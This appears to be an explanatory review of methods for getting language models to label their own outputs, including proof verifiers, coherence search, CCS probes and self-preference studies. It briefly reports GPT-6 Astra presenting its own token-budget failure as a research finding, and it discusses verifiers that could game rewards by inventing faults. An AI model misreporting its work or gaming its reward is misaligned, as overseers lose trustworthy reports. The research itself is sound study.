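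On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-14B was right 27% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 53 percentage points on average. Yet the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81. With such scores, a cut-off of 50 would mark many wrong answers as correct. A much higher cut-off could do considerably better, but finding it requires some answers already known to be right or wrong. On a harder set, where accuracy was 7%, the average gap grew to 66 points.

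Xi and colleagues cite work by Kumaran (2026) that offers an explanation. A model's stated confidence predicts whether it will answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If so, the stated confidence mostly reflects a decision to commit to the answer, and rescaling it cannot add missing evidence about whether the answer is right.

In rubric scoring, the model grades an answer against each of several written criteria instead of answering a single question about it. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes a method in which one model writes several answers, scores them all, and trains on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. People usually write the criteria, so a rubric adds outside information about what a good answer looks like, but the model still decides whether a particular answer meets the criteria.

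Some designs keep an agent's opinion of its own work from the judge. Yang and colleagues give the example of ZeroGUI, a system for training agents that operate computer programs. Its judge receives screenshots of what the agent did but not the agent's claim to have succeeded, and it must reach the same verdict every time it is asked. As a result, fewer failed attempts earn a reward.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 labels proofs

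Agreement and confidence are of little use for mathematical proofs, because there is often no final answer to vote on and a fluent proof can still have a gap. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one model writes proofs in ordinary language and another, the verifier, reviews them without a reference solution. By the end of training, the system labelled new proofs without human help.

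The first labels came from mathematicians, who scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier learned to write a review of each proof and predict its score. If the mathematicians gave a proof $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the reward for the score was $1 - |s' - s|$.

A verifier could earn that full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the fault. So mathematicians also graded a set of reviews, and Shao and colleagues used the grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults in a review exist and justify its score. When they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself measured that quality.

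The automatic labelling of a new proof works as follows:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent reviews, each with a score.
2. Every review that reports a fault (a score of 0 or 0.5) goes through $m$ separate checks. The review is valid if a majority of the checks confirm its findings.
3. If at least $k$ of the reviews with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no review contains a valid fault, the label is 1.
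5. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to a human expert.

Take $n = 6$, $m = 3$ and $k = 2$, values chosen here only to keep the example small. One proof might receive these reviews:

| Review | Score | Checks that confirm the fault | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none needed | – |
| B | 1 | none needed | – |
| C | 1 | none needed | – |
| D | 0.5 | 1 of 3 | no |
| E | 0 | 3 of 3 | yes |
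| F | 0 | 2 of 3 | yes |

The lowest score is 0, and two reviews with that score are valid, so the proof gets the label 0. If only one check had confirmed review F, there would have been one valid review, one short of $k$, and the system would have discarded the proof or asked an expert. If the checks had also rejected review E, no valid fault would have remained and the label would have been 1.

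A majority vote among the reviews would have given a different result, since 1 is the most common score in the table. The rule gives more weight to a confirmed fault because a single real gap invalidates a proof, however many reviewers overlook it. Shao and colleagues argue that the procedure can work because more reviews make it more likely that one finds a real fault, and because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

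The first reason holds only for faults the verifier can sometimes detect. Suppose each review has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault and having it confirmed. The chance that none does is 12% ($0.7^6$) with six reviews and less than 0.1% with twenty. If the verifier never recognises that kind of fault, the proof gets a 1 however many reviews the verifier writes. Voting has the same division between sampling error and systematic error.

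The proof generator and the verifier are also closely related. In each round, Shao and colleagues started the generator from the verifier's weights, and from the second round on they started the verifier from a model that could both write and verify proofs. Every review may therefore miss a flaw that the generator missed.

Human experts limited this for most of the training, and the automatic procedure fully replaced them only in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no figure for the agreement.

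The finished system provides stronger evidence. Mathematicians marked its best proofs for three competitions and judged that it had solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 reviews the system ran on them, so the verifier did not reject good proofs there. It is harder to tell from these results how often the verifier passes bad proofs, the error that matters most for a self-label.

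### Errors in the model's own text

The separate review step was important because Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in a single response tended to label the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws.

They changed this by rewarding honest self-assessment. The generator's reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the generator's own review of it. The review score was high only if the generator's self-assigned score matched the verifier's and the meta-verifier approved the review. If the verifier scored a proof 0, a generator that claimed a 1 got nothing, while one that gave itself a 0 and described the flaws properly got 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate review got 1.

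After this training, when the generator chose the best of 32 attempts by its own scores, the verifier rated the chosen proofs much higher than the average attempt. Because the ratings came from the verifier, this result shows that the generator had learned to predict the verifier.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model's response to an error depends on where the error appears in a conversation. He planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the planted answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without a correction when the error was in its own reply.

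If a model reaches the right answer in a share $a_{\text{user}}$ of cases when the error is the user's, and in a share $a_{\text{own}}$ when it is the model's own, Tsui's measure is

$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

Tsui's "blind spot" score is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when the errors are its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own would score 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, which does not mean that they missed 64.5% of their own errors. Despite the name, the score concerns errors that a model can recognise when they come from someone else.

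Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the drop by 89.3% on average and raised one model's average accuracy from 12% to 87%. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct the planted errors. But every item in the test contains an error, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Tsui attributes the problem to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", whereas examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Training one model on 5,306 examples containing corrections reduced the drop by 76%. Reasoning models showed only a small drop, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

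DeepSeekMath-V2's generator had been through reinforcement learning on reasoning, yet it still overrated its proofs. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because Tsui planted errors in fairly simple problems, where a second look is often enough to catch them, while a gap in an olympiad proof may survive one. The verifier also had the advantages of reviewing the proof as someone else's text and of having learned from experts' scores, so comparing it with the generator doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

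Tsui's results on natural errors suggest that presenting a model's errors as someone else's does little by itself. When he did this with errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have missed some of the rest because they did not check closely, but they probably missed others because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them, and rearranging the prompt will not fix that. The base models that Kadavath and colleagues studied could not distinguish their own words from anyone else's, yet they still overestimated the plausibility of their own samples.

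### Preference for the model's own work

A model that judges its own answers might also favour them. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model is often right to prefer its own answer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites earlier work which found that when strong judges prefer their own answers on checkable tasks, the preference is mostly justified because those answers are correct.

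The usual solution is to compare a judge with other judges of the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank outside models give it. If the outside models rank an answer third and fourth and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the difference is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 places in that model's favour. Writing good answers does not by itself raise this score, because the outside models can rank those answers highly too.

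With these controls, the bias is smaller and less uniform than early reports suggested. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models. Eight favoured their own work, nine were biased against it, and three were close to neutral. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only the Google judge clearly favoured models from its own maker. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* detected no preference for a model's own text over other models' text.

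*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and concluded that judges' uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Half of the experiments that had reported self-preference lost statistical significance, but some evidence of bias remained.

Familiarity may explain part of the remainder. Models tend to give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. The model's verdict would then depend partly on its confidence, because predictable text has a high mean log-probability. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge and still found some self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, it measured a bias of 1.48 for programming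 tasks and 1.03 for medical ones, where 1 means no bias.

A judge that shows no favouritism can still label an answer incorrectly. *M-GATE* points out that its comparison detects only biases that differ between judges, because a bias shared by all three cancels out. A shared mistake cancels out too. If the outside judges also work from left to right, they will rate the answer 20 as highly as the model that wrote it does. The measured self-preference will then be zero, even though every judge has marked a wrong answer as correct.

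Grading by a human standard can expose errors of this kind. The research group Epoch AI gave AI models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the latest round met that standard.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake GPT-6 Astra made in an earlier round, when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

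## Labelling a whole dataset by coherence, and reading labels from activations

The methods described so far label each question separately, so a model's answers to other sums don't affect its label for 2 + 3 × 4. Coherence methods choose all the labels together, so each label is evidence about the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It needs only a list of unlabelled claims and a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant.

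### How Internal Coherence Maximization scores a set of labels

ICM gives each claim $x_i$ a label $y_i$, "true" or "false", and scores the whole labelled set $D$ on two things.

The first is *mutual predictability*. For each claim, the prompt contains all the other claims with their labels, and the model gives a probability to the label in question. The score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

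$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims}).$$

It is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can recognise. The second part, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts the pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule, for instance that two different answers to one sum cannot both be true. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

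where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

This example uses four claims about two sums, with the rule that exactly one claim about each sum is true. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity all labels in a column have the same probability. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| | Correct | Mixed | All true | No carrying |
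|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42 | true | true | true | false |
| 17 + 25 = 32 | false | false | true | true |
| 38 + 14 = 52 | true | false | true | false |
| 38 + 14 = 42 | false | true | true | true |
| Probability of each label, given the other three | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Mutual predictability | −0.42 | −4.82 | −0.21 | −2.04 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Score | −0.42 | −4.82 | −4.21 | −2.04 |

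The correct labelling scores highest. The mixed one breaks no logical rule, but it is incoherent because it accepts the right answer to one sum and a wrong answer to the other, which no single way of adding predicts. The all-true labelling is the most predictable of the four, since three labels of "true" make a fourth likely, and only the penalty for contradictions keeps it from scoring highest.

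The last column is also coherent. Its labels are those that someone who forgets to carry when adding would give. It scores lower here because correct addition is the more natural pattern for the model. If the model itself failed to carry, the 0.90 and the 0.60 might well swap, and ICM would then choose the false labels with the same score that the correct ones have now.

### The search for the best labels

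With 2,000 claims there are $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, too many to compare. ICM therefore builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Claims that share a logical rule with labelled ones get priority.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the other labels.
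4. If this creates a contradiction between two claims, try every consistent pair of labels for them and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Keep the result if the total score has gone up. If it has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The number $T$ starts at 10 and falls towards 0.01, so the search can recover from a poor start but becomes stricter later. The search takes two to four such rounds per claim on average.

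Wen and colleagues explain most of these choices by the problems they avoid. Without starting labels, the context doesn't make the task clear enough, and the model labels claims almost at random. If every claim starts with a label, the search often gets stuck near those labels. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, because later rounds can revise them.

The repair step matters because a new, correct label may contradict several older, wrong ones, and without repairs the search would reject the correct label. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions. Judging by the table, this may be because at their usual $\alpha$ of 50, the all-true labelling would score −14.3, higher than the correct labelling's −21.1.

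How much the logical rules matter depends on the task. Without them, the search nearly always gave every example the same label when the task was to compare two replies, but rarely did so on factual questions. The rules are also weak. Under the rule for mathematics, two different answers cannot both be true but can both be false, so there is no penalty for labelling everything false. Wen and colleagues regard mutual predictability as the more important part of the score.

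### What the labels achieved

In the three main tests, ICM labelled between 2,000 and 2,600 examples. Wen and colleagues then trained the same model on those labels and tested it on new examples. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others.

| Task | ICM's labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
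| GSM8K: is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, where many people hold a misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca: which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The reference labels in the first two rows are ground truth. In the third row, each label is one human annotator's choice, and the test measured agreement with the majority of four people. ICM therefore came close to true labels and did slightly better than noisy human ones.

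Wen and colleagues also made a set of labels as accurate as ICM's but with the errors placed at random. When each set was used as examples in a prompt, ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, their errors fall where that understanding is wrong, which is also where a blind spot would be.

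Models do much better than people on a fourth task. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. ICM's labels gave 80% accuracy, the same as true labels. Five human annotators got about 60% on a sample of 100 pairs, so their labels would have been a poor guide to what the model could do.

Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can bring out only *salient* concepts, meaning those the model already has and readily applies to the task. They demonstrated this limit with a task designed to be impossible. They made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that one as the better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

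The largest test used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. A faster version of ICM labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. It splits the data into parts, trains the model on all parts but one, and relabels the part left out. Wen and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant against it. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

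The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where answers are more clearly right or wrong. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't directly measure correctness.

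### A cheaper method that does nearly as well

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which parts of ICM account for its gains. Their simplest test used a prompt with a few randomly labelled examples. On Alpaca, one such example brought the model's performance to within a percentage point of what it achieved with true labels. Across the three main tasks, random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and a prompt with many examples with true labels. Most of the gain on some of these tasks therefore comes from showing the model what kind of question it has to answer.

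Their best simple method is *bootstrapped few-shot labelling* with a consistency rule:

1. Ask the model to label some claims with no examples in the prompt.
2. Change labels where needed to remove contradictions, trusting the model's most confident label in each group.
3. Put eight of these labelled claims in a prompt, half true and half false, and use it to label a new batch.
4. Repeat with more examples in the prompt.

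Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, although each round favours labels that the previous rounds make likely. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained the model on the labels, the method closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on true labels. With prompts alone, it closed 83–100% of that gap. It is also much faster than ICM. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model, because every check involves all the labels so far, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

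These results come from training sets of about 2,000 examples and do not hold at about 30,000. With the larger sets, models trained on true labels gained roughly another ten percentage points of accuracy. Models trained on self-labels gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some of those runs fell to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues plausibly suggest that a small training set mostly draws out what a model can already do, whereas a large one can teach it something new, and self-labels contain nothing new to teach. They did not test ICM on the larger sets.

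They also give reasons to discount some of ICM's figures. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the true labels, because it forced all answers with the same true label to get the same self-label. Four of the answers to one question named London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government, and all four count as false. If a model recognises one of them as false, the rule makes it label the other three correctly too. In the author task, they found that the untrained model scored about 75%, not the roughly 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported, so ICM contributed much less to the 80% score than it had appeared to.

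ICM was also hard to reproduce. With the published code and settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the run finished, and someone without an answer key could not have known when to stop it.

### Contrast-consistent search

ICM uses the model's output probabilities, while an earlier method applies the idea of coherence to activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to recover what a model represents as true even when its output is false. CCS fits a probe without labels, using only the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

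Each yes-or-no question becomes a pair of texts. For "Are cats mammals?", the text $x^+$ ends with "Yes" and $x^-$ ends with "No". The model processes both, and the method records the activations. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word. Finally, a linear probe converts each activation into a probability $p$ that the text is true. The probe's weights are the ones that minimise this loss, averaged over all questions:

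$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is for consistency and is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second is for confidence and is zero when the probe is certain that at least one of the texts is false.

The loss needs both terms. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text is useless but has a consistency loss of 0; its confidence loss is 0.25 per question. A probe that gives 0 to every text has a confidence loss of 0, but its consistency loss is 1 per question. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04. The method then averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

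The loss stays the same if true and false are swapped, so it cannot determine which side is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, which requires some ground truth. They also describe a way to identify the true side in principle, using statements joined by "and".

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The model's activations still separated true from false even though its answers had become less accurate.

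### Why arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions is consistent in this way. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model other than truth would be.

The proof is short. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. Since $h$ is 0 or 1, one of the two probabilities is 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is $h$. A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. Given any probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss, in a version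 of the formula that treats true and false symmetrically.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. In practice the result depends on which features stand out in the activations, and no theory guarantees that truth is one of them.

So Farquhar and colleagues added features to the prompts and checked what the probes found. The probes had to tell whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the first experiment, they randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, though others with different random starting points did not.

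A second experiment added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert everyone copies. Alice called each review positive or negative at random, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated the opinion several times.

The activations still encoded the sentiment of the reviews. A plot of the activations showed two large groups, divided by Alice's opinion, with a smaller division by sentiment within each. The information CCS needed was therefore available, but nothing in its objective favoured sentiment over Alice's opinion.

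### When another feature is more salient than truth

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to this criticism, because it requires the labels to form a concept that the model recognises, not just satisfy a logical rule. ICM also beat CCS by 10 to 28 percentage points on their three main tasks. But a model can recognise the concept "agrees with Alice" as well, so labels that track Alice's opinions could also be mutually predictable.

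Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on data where other features competed with truth. They compared CCS and several other probes with bootstrapped few-shot labelling, which they used in place of ICM because it needs less compute and is about as accurate. No method used written reasoning before giving a verdict.

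For each GSM8K problem, the methods had to identify which of two solutions was correct. Canavan and colleagues then added a sentence in which the user mentions that a professor gave the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. The effect was smaller when the added feature was less salient. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a different verb tense by less than two.

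Canavan and colleagues ran a second test that needed no added text. They used LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels followed political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exception was a group of methods that combined many probes, but these did not reliably help on other data.

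This failure differs from the one with the poems, where the model could not infer which concept the researchers had in mind. Here the prompt names the right concept, but the labels follow another one that is more prominent to the model. The labels can be perfectly coherent, but their errors are systematic, falling on true statements from one political side and false statements from the other.

A good method should be unsure about questions that have no true answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with claims about what policy ought to be, and measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if it takes a firm position only on the mathematics. No method without true labels for the task reached 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*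 (2026), a summary of the same work, adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

The balance of the data also matters, because a set in which nearly every answer is right offers little contrast to learn from. Canavan and colleagues gave the methods a set of computer commands that was 99% or 100% safe, then tested how well they could separate safe commands from malicious ones. No method that learned from this set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. On GSM8K, CCS also got worse when all the solutions in the set were correct but, to the researchers' surprise, not when all of them were wrong.

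*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes one fix, which is to group similar pairs of activations and subtract each group's average, so that a feature such as the professor's opinion should cancel out. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the GSM8K problems with the professor, and it made no appreciable difference.

These experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the effects are in current models. But they show that good results on standard benchmarks are weak evidence about other data, because truth happens to be the most salient feature of those benchmarks. Where people cannot check the answers, nobody would notice if the labels tracked another feature instead of truth.

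### The theoretical case for coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a mathematical account of why coherence should lead to accuracy at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, with each answer predicted from the ones before it:

$$\chi = \log_2 P(y_1) + \log_2 P(y_2 \mid y_1) + \log_2 P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2) + \dots$$

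ICM's score differs slightly, because the model predicts each label from *all* the others. Under both scores, the most coherent set of answers can differ from the set of individually most probable answers. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It splits the remaining 0.7 evenly among four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries (0.175 each). Mustard is then a more probable burger sauce than mayonnaise (0.35 to 0.3), but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair.

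Coherence with its sign reversed is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model's probabilities. Choosing coherent answers therefore means preferring those with a short description, a standard way to stop a learner from fitting noise. Qiu and colleagues consider a learner that has $N$ answers with true labels and picks the set of answers that best combines agreement with those labels and a short description. Let $b$ be the number of bits that the model needs to describe the *true* answers to all the questions. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the accuracy of the chosen set is then at least

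$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{4b + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With 1,000 true labels and $\delta = 0.05$, this guarantees an accuracy of 77% if the true answers take 10 bits, but only 10% if they take 200. So the guarantee is strong only if the model can already predict the true answers well. A related theorem shows that, in the worst case, the best model is the one whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that process.

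The theory does not establish whether that approximation is good enough. Training brings a model's probabilities close to those of its training text. If much of that text repeats a misconception, the false answers may have shorter descriptions than the true ones. Nobody can calculate $b$ without knowing the true answers, so the model's own probabilities are not enough to confirm that the assumption holds.

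The theorem is meant to explain methods such as ICM, but ICM has no true labels for its task, and the formula guarantees nothing when $N = 0$. Qiu and colleagues reply that the model's earlier training takes the place of the labels, but they offer this as a conjecture, supported by a heuristic argument. The proof also covers only a lower limit on accuracy in unlucky cases. They point out that a method can have the best such limit and still do worse than others on typical problems, and they did not run that comparison.

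They consider the objection that coherence might lead to a set of beliefs that is consistent but false, like a conspiracy theory. They answer that such beliefs would score badly because they contradict so much of what a pretrained model has learned. That seems reasonable for claims that conflict with a large body of text, but it is less convincing for LIAR, where the labels followed political leaning despite the model's training. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether training is enough to identify the right set of beliefs.

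In their own experiments, they repeatedly resampled a 1-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 GSM8K questions, each time using its other answers as context. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. But the runs had peaked at an average of 46%, usually around round 20, and then lost part of the gain. Stopping at the peak would have required knowing the true answers.

### Reading correctness from one answer's activations

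CCS looks for a pattern across many questions. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, instead calculate a score from the activations behind a single answer, with no probe to train. A language model consists of layers, and each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. Circe combines three measurements:

- *Component interaction.* Circe runs each feed-forward part with and without that layer's attention output and takes the difference. It then measures how closely this difference points in the same direction as the attention outputs of the four preceding layers. The match tends to be closer for correct answers.
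- *Geometry.* This measures how far the activations move from layer to layer and how sharply they change direction.
- *Likelihood.* This is a rescaled version of the mean log-probability.

Miao and colleagues compared Circe with two probes that other researchers had trained on labelled data. ITI was trained on ready-made answers to TruthfulQA questions, and MIND on automatically labelled text based on Wikipedia. The comparison also included CoE-R, an earlier method that uses only the geometry of the activations. The table gives each method's AUROC on answers written by Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

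| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI (trained on labels) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| MIND (trained on labels) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| CoE-R (no labels) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Circe | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The trained probes performed close to chance, even on TruthfulQA, although one of them had been trained on its questions. But the comparison was uneven, because both probes were tested on material unlike their training data, whereas Miao and colleagues had chosen the weights of Circe's three measurements using answers with known correctness, mostly from the same benchmarks as the test. Those weights matter, since component interaction counts for 76% of the score on knowledge questions and 7% on reasoning. CoE-R needs no such weights and still beat both probes, so the advantage does not come entirely from the labelled answers.

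The result is evidence that a probe trained on one kind of answer can fail on another. True labels can still help when they come from the same task. In the tests by Burns and colleagues, a probe trained on such labels beat CCS by more than 12 points.

Circe ranks answers better than chance, but labels made from its scores would still mark many wrong answers as correct. A cut-off that accepts 95% of the correct answers also accepts, on average across five models, 64% of the wrong ones in mathematics and 86% on knowledge questions.

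## Where self-labels follow the model's belief instead of the truth

A label that only copies the model's own judgement can still match the truth most of the time, because models are usually more likely to accept their right answers than their wrong ones. The table shows the four combinations of truth and self-judgement, using 2 + 3 × 4 as the example and invented counts for 1,000 answers.

| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
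|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A: 700 (14, accepted) | B: 50 (14, rejected) |
| Answer is wrong | C: 150 (20, accepted) | D: 100 (20, rejected) |

Labels that track the truth mark every answer in the top row "correct", while labels that copy the model's verdict mark every answer in the left column "correct". The two kinds of label agree on the 800 answers in cells A and D, so only the 200 answers in B and C can show which kind a model produces. Labels that copy the verdict are wrong on all 200 of these, yet they are 80% accurate over the full set.

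### Testing probes where truth and self-judgement disagree

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applied this test to probes, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were either mathematics problems with numerical answers or questions about which actor played a given film character.

Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that had at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. A pair stayed in the dataset only if the model was confident about both answers, giving "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the model was asked whether the answer was correct, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a yes or no the model had already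 written.

The models often misjudged their answers to these questions, though not always in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 93% of its right answers in mathematics, but also 75% of its wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 89% of its wrong answers about films, but also 67% of its right ones.

Lu then looked for two directions in the activations, one for truth and one for self-judgement. If $\mu_A$ is the average activation in cell A, and so on, the directions are

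$$W_{\text{judgement}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big],$$

$$W_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big].$$

The judgement direction comes from comparing accepted with rejected answers, separately among right and wrong answers, so that truth cancels out. The truth direction comes from comparing right with wrong answers, separately among accepted and rejected answers, so that self-judgement cancels out. Lu scored each answer by taking the dot product of its activation and the direction.

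Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for accepted answers and −2 for rejected ones. The truth direction is then (2, 0) and the judgement direction is (0, 4). A probe built only from cells A and D, where truth and self-judgement agree, would use $\mu_A - \mu_D$ = (2, 4). It scores right, accepted answers 10 and wrong, rejected ones −10, so it separates those two cells perfectly. But it scores wrong, accepted answers 6 and right, rejected ones −6. The sign of the score matches self-judgement instead of truth in these cases because self-judgement has the larger effect on the activations.

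Lu calculated the directions on one kind of question and tested them on the other, using only the answers in cells B and C. The last column of the table gives results for a simpler probe, the average activation of all right answers minus that of all wrong ones. This probe uses true labels and no self-judgements. All figures are averages over the middle and later layers.

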